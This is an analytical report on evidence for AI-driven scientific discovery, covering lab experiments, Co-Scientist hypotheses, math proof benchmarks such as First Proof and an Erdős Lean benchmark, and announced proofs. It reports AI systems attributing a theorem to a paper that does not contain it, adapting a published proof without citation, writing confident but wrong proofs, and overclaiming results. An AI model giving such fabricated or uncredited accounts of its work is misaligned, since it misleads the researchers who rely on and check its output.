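Errors are easier to miss in an explanation than in an experiment. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on molecular cloning, a routine procedure in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put the result into bacteria, which copy it. GPT-5's task was to get more successful bacterial colonies from the same amount of DNA.

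The baseline was a commercial kit that joins DNA with matching ends in one tube at one temperature. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten changes to the joining step, scientists tested them, and the best results went into the next prompt. The scientists tested 44 reactions across the five rounds. In one separate round, they tested 13 of GPT-5's ideas for getting the DNA into the bacteria.

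The scientists measured each reaction only once in these rounds, which makes the best result look better than it is. If none of the 44 reactions were better than the baseline and a single measurement were typically off by 30%, the best would still appear about 66% better on average. They therefore retested the top eight. Many had smaller effects the second time, but the retest confirmed the improvement in one from the fifth round.

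OpenAI writes that GPT-5 "introduced a novel mechanism that improved cloning efficiency by 79x", but most of this gain came from concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA. Spinning them down and removing half of the liquid improved efficiency 36-fold on its own. The new mechanism, which uses two proteins that help matching DNA ends pair, improved it 2.6-fold. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier method also concentrated the cells, though at a different stage, and that another protein had already improved similar joining reactions about 2.5-fold.

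The evidence for the 2.6-fold gain is good. Each protein alone made the reaction perform worse than the baseline, but the two together improved it across three independent experiments. OpenAI found no earlier method that relied on the pair in this way, although one DNA-copying method had benefited from each of them. OpenAI doesn't expect the new reaction to replace the standard one for most purposes.

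Human scientists did the laboratory work but gave GPT-5 almost no guidance. OpenAI fixed the prompts in advance and allowed no other input except clarifying questions. But people had chosen a task with quick experiments and a clear score, and they postponed reactions that needed materials they didn't have. A robot later repeated one protocol from the first round. The gain was 2.13-fold, compared with 2.39-fold when people ran it, though the robot got only about a tenth as many colonies. This supports the result but isn't an independent replication, because Red Queen Bio helped build the robot.

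### Bacterial gene transfer

The best-known match with an unpublished result came from Google's Co-Scientist, a system of Gemini agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, small stretches of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI needs a protein shell to hold its DNA and a tail to inject it into a new cell. It makes its own shell but has to take a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria.

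He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) had found a nearly identical cf-PICI in seven species of bacteria, even though a phage's tail usually fits only one. In *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, they explain how the cf-PICI moves between species. Bacteria release cf-PICI shells without tails, and the shells then pick up tails from the phages of other species. To test this, they mixed shells from one species with phage tails from another and checked which bacteria the combined particles could enter.

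Before publishing this, the team asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs spread between species. BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reports that nobody in the team had shared the hypothesis. Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses in two days, and its top-ranked one was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of many different phages. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

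Critics objected that much of the answer had already been published. In 2023 the team had published a paper on how cf-PICIs take phage tails, and Co-Scientist had access to that paper. The researchers believed at the time that a cf-PICI could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist may have found the answer partly because it did not account for this supposed limit. Penadés largely accepts the critics' point. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he says in an article republished by Fanatical Futurist (2025).

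He replies that the team tried other AI systems and none found the answer. This suggests that putting the pieces together took some ability, though he doesn't say how many attempts each system had. He adds that some of them failed even when given the paper that described the answer, but this makes those systems a poor test of how hard the question was.

The match is more impressive than the CAR-T prediction because "how does this spread?" has many more possible answers than "does this increase killing?" But the 2023 paper narrowed the possible answers considerably by pointing to tails.

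Comparing two days with a decade is misleading. He and his colleagues write that they investigated because they had hypothesised that the shells might join other phages' tails. Co-Scientist matched that hypothesis but did none of the experiments that confirmed it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that the insight would have saved the team years. Whether it would have depends on how long they had worked before they thought of it.

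The hypotheses that Co-Scientist ranked lower may be a better test, because hindsight can't have influenced the choice of question if nobody knew the answers in advance. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these hypotheses opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories.

### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

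Co-Scientist has also made predictions that scientists later tested. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists reviewed 30 of its top suggestions and chose five to test in the laboratory. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells.

Gottweis and colleagues present binimetinib, a melanoma drug, as one of the three successes. In an earlier phase II trial, doctors had already given it to leukaemia patients who had relapsed or had not responded to earlier treatments, with limited benefit. Co-Scientist suggested using it as part of a first treatment instead. But when the researchers later asked which patients the drug would suit, the system chose frail people who had already had many treatments, a group much like the one in the trial.

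In a stricter test, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this leukaemia and gave the system no expert feedback. Specialists picked three of its suggestions, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. The table shows the concentration that halved the survival of each cell type.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
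| TK6 (not this leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

A useful drug should harm leukaemia cells at lower concentrations than other cells. KIRA6 clearly did so for KG-1a, and Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold difference. However, harming HL-60 and MOLM-13 leukaemia cells took several times more of the drug than harming the comparison cells. The idea was also only partly new, since researchers had already explored the protein that KIRA6 blocks as a target in this leukaemia, though not with this drug, according to Co-Scientist's own output.

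The system made these predictions before the experiments, which is an advantage over Unutmaz's comparison with old results. But the study had no comparison group. If the specialists had picked five drugs from a random list, one or two might also have harmed the cells, so three out of five is hard to interpret.

*Conjecture Machines* reports a study of liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, in which Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested two drugs he chose himself alongside three chosen by Co-Scientist. In human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring and neither of Peltz's did. This is encouraging but could easily be luck. Given that two of the five drugs worked, both would be among Co-Scientist's three picks 30% of the time even if it were no better than Peltz at choosing.

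### Open problems graded by models

Many open questions in theoretical physics are mathematical, so answering them takes a proof or a calculation rather than an experiment. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 open questions from the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. Seven models each submitted one solution per question, with up to 12 hours for each question and no web access.

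Four models graded each submission independently, with no reference answers and no human graders. They classified it as a solution, partial progress or nothing new, and rated partial progress as trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough. The table shows how many of the 82 problems each grader marked as solved, for five of the seven solvers.

| Solver | Graded by GPT-5.6 Sol | Graded by Kimi K3 | Graded by GLM-5.3 | Graded by Qwen3.8-Max |
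|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

All four graders ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with an average of 14%, but they often disagreed about individual solutions. Astra had 15 solutions that at least one grader accepted, but only eight that all four accepted. Across all solvers, 18 problems had a solution that at least one grader accepted, and ten had a solution that all four accepted.

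Of all the graders, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the highest scores to the two OpenAI models (itself and one other) and the lowest scores to every other model. It may favour arguments that resemble its own. Or it may be the best grader, accepting difficult proofs that the others wrongly rejected and catching mistakes that they missed. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The graders disagreed even more about whether a submission claimed too much. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged overclaiming in 30% of the solutions by GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, while GLM-5.3 flagged it in 93% of the same solutions.

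Two checks that share an assumption can also agree on a wrong answer. On a counting problem in physics, Kimi K3's program matched a brute-force calculation, but both used the same wrong convention, and only a separate mathematical identity exposed the mistake. Spears's simulation and theory had a similar weakness, because one model had written both.

Nine of the ten problems with a unanimously accepted solution are in physics, but this doesn't show that models are better at physics than at mathematics. Li and colleagues wanted answers that were easy to check, so they chose famous conjectures in mathematics, including Goldbach's from 1742, and narrower questions in physics that extend a known construction.

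Models are a poor substitute for experts at judging which ideas are worth testing. Bao and colleagues had three models rate scientific hypotheses, and none of their ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' own. Two models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' hypotheses, but the scientists' ratings did not support this. Judging an idea is different from checking a proof, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often the graders in OpenProblemBench were wrong. To find out, Li and colleagues recommend giving human specialists a sample of the solutions, including some that every model rejected, without telling them the models' verdicts.

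## Controlled tests that remove the expert's help

In OpenProblemBench, language models did both the solving and the grading. The First Proof project also leaves the solving to machines, but specialists grade the results. Its scores are some of the best evidence on how often a model can solve a research problem without help, which can't be measured from a model's joint successes with experts.

### Solved problems with unpublished answers

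First Proof's organisers collect questions that mathematicians encountered in their own research and have since answered. The organisers therefore know that each problem has a solution and roughly how long a proof needs to be. The answers have never been online, so the systems can search the web as a mathematician would without finding them.

For the first batch, in February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues chose ten questions with proofs of about five pages or less. Most were lemmas, smaller results that the mathematicians needed for longer papers. The organisers posted the questions with encrypted answers and released the answers about a week later.

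The secrecy was imperfect because the organisers had tried about 20 candidate questions on commercial models, whose developers kept the conversations for at least three days (Google) or 30 days (OpenAI). Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that the systems in the organisers' own tests wrote a confident proof for every problem but got only problems 9 and 10 right. A proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 already existed. Hairer's overlooked sketch for problem 1 made less difference, because the systems couldn't fill its gaps.

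### The February batch and its undocumented help

Anyone could attempt the February batch, using their own computers and methods. OpenAI used an unreleased model that was still in training. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, and later versions solved problem 6 and, two days after that, problem 4. On 20 February, the company thought that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). Its chief scientist had put the number at six on 14 February.

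Besides picking the best of a few attempts, OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and passed text between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. Suggesting a strategy counts as guidance, much like Hubáček's advice to Bolzano. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which proofs received which kinds of help, and the examples in the appendix it added later "aim to simulate" the exchanges.

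In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe testing two versions of Aletheia without human help in solving the problems. They pasted in the problems and passed the outputs through a fixed checking prompt, without replying to either version. Both versions answered the same six problems and returned no answer to the other four. One version got four right and the other got five, if we count a split verdict on problem 8 as correct. The team reports six correct because it took the better answer to each problem, and it admits that its own expertise helped it choose.

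Five of seven experts accepted the proof of problem 8. Feng and colleagues found that all seven essentially agreed about the mathematics. None of the experts pointed to an error, but they disagreed about whether some sketchy steps needed more than minor revisions.

Two researchers also solved problem 10 with the publicly available Gemini 3 Deep Think, by sampling its outputs and combining the best ones. Their method was as efficient as Aletheia's and took much less computing to find. Human selection apparently replaced some of the computing that Aletheia needed.

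The organisers couldn't verify anyone's account, because they hadn't run the systems themselves or enforced rules about how people used them. Even a full set of published prompts can't prove there were no other runs. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked in Howlett's article, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" Harvard FAS reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet and that it could be hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI.

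### One attempt, 24 hours and 30 referees

For the next batch, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch*. Each system could use only publicly available models. The systems received ten problems and had 24 hours, with one attempt at each problem and no further interaction. The organisers published the code, logs, costs, proofs and referee reports.

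The contributors also wrote down in advance what was new in their own proof and how hard they thought the problem was. These statements make it possible to check whether a system found the decisive idea, found a different one or avoided the difficulty.

The organisers asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight. They tested several models on the candidates with a 30-minute limit, and the providers agreed to keep no data. The organisers dropped two candidates that turned out to follow quickly from published results, and the models solved none of the remaining ten. The scores therefore don't measure the share of everyday lemmas that a model can prove, which is probably higher.

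Four systems took part: three harnesses from universities and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. They produced 39 submissions instead of 40 because repeated errors in OpenAI's service stopped one harness, ProofCouncil, from answering problem 6. Thirty specialists refereed the proofs, with two or three reviewing each one, and they did not know which system had written it. A proof passed if the verdict was "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions".

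| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | The same model, without a harness | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | About $1,014 |

UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as the single prompt, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil did better, passing problems 3 and 5, which no other system passed. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) report in *ProofCouncil* that the system cost about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for the single prompt. Momus's result may understate what it can do, because its developers found signs of technical faults in at least four of its calls.

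The time that people had needed was a poor guide to what the systems would find hard:

| Problem | Time the contributors reported | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of their working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5, equations with random noise | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattices | Four to five months, including work on a larger conjecture | 2 of 3 |

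ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof of problem 6 cost $11, and all three referees found it correct and complete. No system made substantial progress on problem 4.

### A Möbius band proof moved to a new setting

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had proved a 1977 conjecture about Möbius bands, which are made by giving a paper strip a half twist and joining its ends. The conjecture says that a strip of width 1 must be longer than √3 (about 1.73) if the paper bends smoothly without stretching or passing through itself.

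For First Proof, Schwartz changed the strip to one made of flat triangles. Putting each triangle into place must shorten its edge on the strip's border and lengthen its other two edges. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit. The published theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that lengths don't change, but its proof can be adapted. Schwartz wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his proof could probably do this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

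Three systems solved the problem, and all three followed Schwartz's paper. ProofCouncil's proof adapted parts of it line by line, with the same terms and the same letters for labels, and never cited it. UCLA's proof cited older papers on Möbius bands but not Schwartz's. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, called this omission "pretty shocking". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper only as background to the second half of its proof, though it was the first half that followed the paper closely. Abouzaid and colleagues write that such a solution from a person would have been flagged for plagiarism.

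All three proofs passed with minor revisions because the organisers had told referees not to lower the grade of a correct and comprehensible proof, however bad its citations. That rule is sensible for judging whether a proof is right, but these passes are mainly evidence that the systems can find a relevant proof and adapt it, not that they could have found the central idea. ProofCouncil also added its own construction from six triangles in the second half, which surprised the referees.

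### Citations in place of proofs

In other submissions, a citation replaced the proof of the hardest step. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the problem itself. It attributed the theorem to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such statement.

The model's mistake on problem 5 was subtler. The problem asks whether a randomly changing system can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The model used a published result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows a negligible set of exceptions. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty, and the referees thought a non-specialist would struggle to find the error.

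Momus cited a paper for a definition, but a referee said that nobody had yet defined the concept in the required generality when that paper appeared. Momus also tried to prove the wrong answer to problems 1 and 8. UCLA's harness answered problem 4 by proving a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.

Problem 3 shows that a pass doesn't always mean a complete answer. In this problem, some weights add up to 1, and you keep each one independently with probability p. The problem is to find every p for which, whatever the weights are, the ones you keep have at least probability p of adding up to p or more. This fails for p = 0.4. With three equal weights, you must keep at least two to reach 0.4, and the probability of that is only 35.2%.

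The contributors had proved that the inequality holds for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their main idea was to connect the question with a conjecture almost 40 years old, and none of the systems made this connection. ProofCouncil instead proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees judged these results correct and novel, and passed them, although they leave most small values of p undecided. The contributors' answer is also incomplete, and they suspect that a complete one may be as hard to prove as the old conjecture.

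Some of the proofs that failed would have been useful to an expert. Referees asked for major revisions to UCLA's proof of problem 8 and two proofs of problem 10. One referee thought a specialist could fix ProofCouncil's proof of problem 10 in two days to a week. These proofs might have become successful demonstrations with an expert's help, so the scores don't measure how much a specialist and a model could do together.

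### Nine of ten in October

The October batch used longer problems, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The scale ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its correctness score averaged 0.5 or more, according to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems and the models they used.

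| System | Main model or models | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Astra Pro, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same model, without a harness | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five problems withheld |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

The organisers introduced negative scores so that systems would give no answer instead of a wrong one. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns and a blank scores zero, a system should submit a proof only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Siege submitted five proofs, and three were correct. A mathematician who has to check every answer might prefer Siege to a system that gets four right but submits more wrong proofs, though the table ranks Siege lower.

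A harness can increase or reduce the number of problems a model solves. MerLean solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, although Astra was one of its models. ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra alone did not, but it missed one that Astra solved. According to First Proof, ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, or about $210 per correct solution, while Astra's cost $36, or about $5 per correct solution. ProofCouncil's net gain of two problems therefore cost over $900 per problem. The organisers worry that such costs could become a barrier to basic research.

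Humanize cost about $2,000, and every proof it submitted contained major errors. Reviewers thought it was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

The citations and writing were weaker than the mathematics. Reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition. An expert who used these proofs would still have to rewrite many of them and trace their sources.

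OpenAI and Anthropic both gave First Proof unrestricted donations and had systems in the test. The organisers ran the systems themselves and hid the systems' names from the referees, which makes it hard for a donor to influence the grades.

### Totals across systems and batches

The systems tested in June passed seven problems between them, but no single system passed more than six. Those tested in October solved all ten problems between them, but none solved more than nine.

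To get the combined total, a mathematician would have to run every system and recognise the correct proof each time. On problem 5 in June, ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both presented what looked like a complete proof, but only ProofCouncil's was right. Choosing between them takes a specialist, so the combined total depends on the expert help that the test was designed to remove. Aletheia's total of six correct answers in February has the same problem, because it combines the results of two versions.

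Automatic selection can't yet fully replace selection by experts. Schmitt and colleagues report that ProofCouncil's critic, a component that reviews each draft, accepted a faulty proof of problem 8 and rejected the proof of problem 3 at every stage, although the referees passed that proof.

Adding up the batches would be even more misleading, because the rules changed each time:

| | February | June | October |
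|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Four verdicts | Scores from −1 to 1 |
| Negative scores for wrong answers | No | No | Yes |

The systems changed as well. ProofCouncil's scores of 6 and 9 add up to 15 out of 20, but that 75% is not the success rate of any single version, because its main model changed from GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra between the tests. The size of its improvement is also uncertain. First Proof reports that it answered two more problems correctly than in June, but the recorded verdicts show three more. The difference is presumably problem 6, which the organisers thought ProofCouncil would probably have solved without the technical errors.

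Ten problems are also too few to separate systems with similar scores. In October, ProofCouncil did better than GPT-6 Astra on three of the four problems where their results differed. If each system had been equally likely to do better on each of those four, a split at least this uneven would occur 62.5% of the time. We can be much more confident that both are better than Humanize, which solved none.

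Results from outside the official test need even more care. Jiang and colleagues report that their own harness, Ansatz, succeeded on nine of the ten October problems, the same nine as ProofCouncil. But a language model decided which proofs to accept, no expert graded them, and the researchers let two of the searches run past their original time limit. They say the two sets of results are not comparable.

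### Open conjectures checked in Lean

First Proof needs new problems and new refereeing for each round. The benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, of Epoch AI and the University of Manchester, avoids both by using open problems and having Lean check the answers. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from his catalogue of Erdős problems for their interest and apparent difficulty. A system can succeed by either proving or disproving a conjecture.

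Each model works without web access but has an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the given statement, adds no axioms beyond Lean's usual three, and passes a second check from scratch by Lean's kernel. These checks prevent a model from redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial.

People still have to get the statements right. Fifty of them come from Formal Conjectures, the library in which Alexeev and Mixon found a mistake. The researchers formalised the other 18 automatically, and Bloom reviewed them.

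A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, with one attempt per conjecture and limits of $300 and 72 hours. It disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

Problem 74 is about networks that are almost bipartite, meaning that two colours are almost enough to give linked points different colours. Erdős and two coauthors asked whether a network could need infinitely many colours even if any part with n points could be coloured with two after deleting at most f(n) links. They suspected that it could, however slowly f(n) grew. The model proved that three colours always suffice if f(n) grows slowly enough.

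The harness undercounted spending against the $300 limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this afterwards by discarding a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. However, the harness would have shown the model about $140 remaining when it had actually spent $300, and the model might have worked differently with the correct figure.

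### Five solutions for $220,000

The two researchers made further attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures for a total of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. The benchmark run had cost roughly $20,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
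| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks how small the largest member of a set of n positive whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of two such as {1, 2, 4, 8} meet this condition, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known constructions had brought this fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as you like.

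In repeated attempts, success depended much more on the problem than on luck. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at problems 74 and 126. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures, trying each two to five times. Rerunning the model made a difference mainly for the three problems with mixed results, where it succeeded in four of ten attempts. These figures are rough because budgets and settings varied.

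The scores may underestimate the models' mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean, especially if it first has to formalise standard results that Mathlib lacks. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, which mathematicians would often accept as a final answer.

These are launch scores from September 2026, and later models' scores will be hard to compare with them directly. OpenAI's October release solved many of the benchmark's problems, so later models may have seen those solutions in training. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest removing any conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

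### What both tests fix and leave out

Since June, First Proof has followed three rules that demonstrations usually lack: nobody can guide a system during the test, the organisers report every problem whether or not a system solves it, and they publish the costs. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark follows the same rules. These rules make it possible to calculate a success rate, but only for the kind of problem in the test.

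People still choose the problems, and their choice greatly affects the score. GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of First Proof's October problems and 3% of Bloom's conjectures. Much of the difference must come from the problems themselves, because mathematicians had already found short proofs for First Proof's, while Bloom looked for the most difficult and interesting open ones. The need for Lean proofs and the different rules probably also contributed. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) samples conjectures at random instead of choosing notable ones.

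Researchers' everyday open problems may be somewhere in between. Before the June batch, Schmitt and coauthors collected 30 of them, mostly from colleagues at ETH Zurich, and ran ProofCouncil on each at an average cost of about $213. Of the 21 answers that the researchers had reviewed, five were complete solutions, two were promising, eight made useful partial progress and two solved an easier version of the question. The team improved the system between runs, so these results don't measure a single version of it.

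Neither test covers long projects. First Proof uses problems with human proofs of at most 12 pages and gives systems a day. Adamczewski and Bloom allow three days and don't limit proof length, but each attempt addresses a single statement that someone else has made precise.

These tests also leave out choosing the questions and developing the theory needed to answer them. Abouzaid and colleagues give the example of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's new way of describing how they change. Even for short results, finding the right statement can be harder than proving it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says this is often true of the crucial lemmas in his own work.

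In Problem 7 of the June batch, for example, Sucharit Sarkar of the University of California, Los Angeles, asked whether a certain space, built from the ways of pairing up the letters of a word, can always be shrunk to a point. He wrote beforehand that the new part was the definition of the space. After that, he and his coauthors spent two or three hours trying to prove that part of the answer was yes, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four systems also found counterexamples, but the problem they were given included the definition.

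## Results announced as autonomous and the human share in them

First Proof and the Erdős benchmark fix their problems in advance and report every failure, but the most famous AI proofs of 2026 came from runs that companies or their employees organised and announced themselves. Outside mathematicians or proof checkers confirmed the results, so their correctness isn't in doubt. It is much less clear what people did while the models were working, and two of the best-known results, on the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, were never announced as autonomous.

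### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart.

Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. A point well inside the grid has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes these distances equal to 1. Other distances give each point more neighbours, but the number grows very slowly as the grid gets larger. The model replaced the whole-number coordinates with numbers from larger systems in algebraic number theory. It used an infinite sequence of ever larger systems rather than a single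 one, which Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, describe as a new ingredient.

OpenAI calls the result autonomous, and the evidence for this is good. Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Bloom writes that the original proof was "completely valid". Two OpenAI mathematicians asked Daniel Litt to check it, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. People contributed a lot afterwards. Nine of them simplified and generalised the argument in the *Remarks*, and one of the nine, Will Sawin, showed that δ, for which the model had given no value, can be 0.014.

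OpenAI also published an abridged version of the model's reasoning. After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing, but it had picked this problem because a model had already solved it. The company had been trying the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but didn't say how many. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that the prompts behind this and similar results remained unpublished.

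The wording of the prompt matters because even a short hint can help. In the *Remarks*, Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. His first hint for this problem is to look for a counterexample, and his second is to generalise the best known construction. A k-bit hint saves an expert from trying up to 2^k possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" is only one bit, but Gowers values it more highly here because most experts believed the conjecture and it had never occurred to him to try disproving it. If OpenAI's prompt asked for a disproof, it gave the model this first hint.

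### The Jacobian conjecture

In July, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that move points by polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* explains that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map is reversible in a small region around every point, and the conjecture says that it must then be reversible everywhere. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge's map has a constant determinant but sends several points to the same point, so it can't be reversed.

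The counterexample is unusually easy to check for a famous result, because a computer algebra program can expand the determinant and anyone can substitute the points into the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant separate from Lean. Lean versions appeared the same day.

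The human share is harder to determine. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map. "Work leading to" could mean that the model wrote down the formula or that it narrowed a search that Alpöge then finished. A mathematician and a model found the map together, and checking it, though easy, does not show who found what.

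### OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it doesn't, because a smooth force can push a fluid at rest until its speed grows without bound in a finite time, while its energy stays finite. OpenAI published the proof on 8 September in prose and in Lean.

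OpenAI has described in detail how it reached its result. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The system consisted of many agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. A and B ask for a proof that flows stay smooth, while C and D ask for a disproof, which may use an external force on the fluid. Staff assigned the proof versions and the disproof versions to separate groups of agents.

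Staff also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, showing that such a fluid can develop a singularity even with no external force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, used Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group, and put them in new prompts. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and had received such prompts. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours for the Lean version.

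This result isn't autonomous by the definition used here. The Euler problem was an easier warm-up, like the flat-space equation that Lupsasca gave GPT-5 Pro, and people decided when to use its solution. The choice was fairly obvious, since researchers often work on the two sets of equations in parallel. OpenAI says the later prompts drew on the agents' own results, but selecting the useful ones is also guidance.

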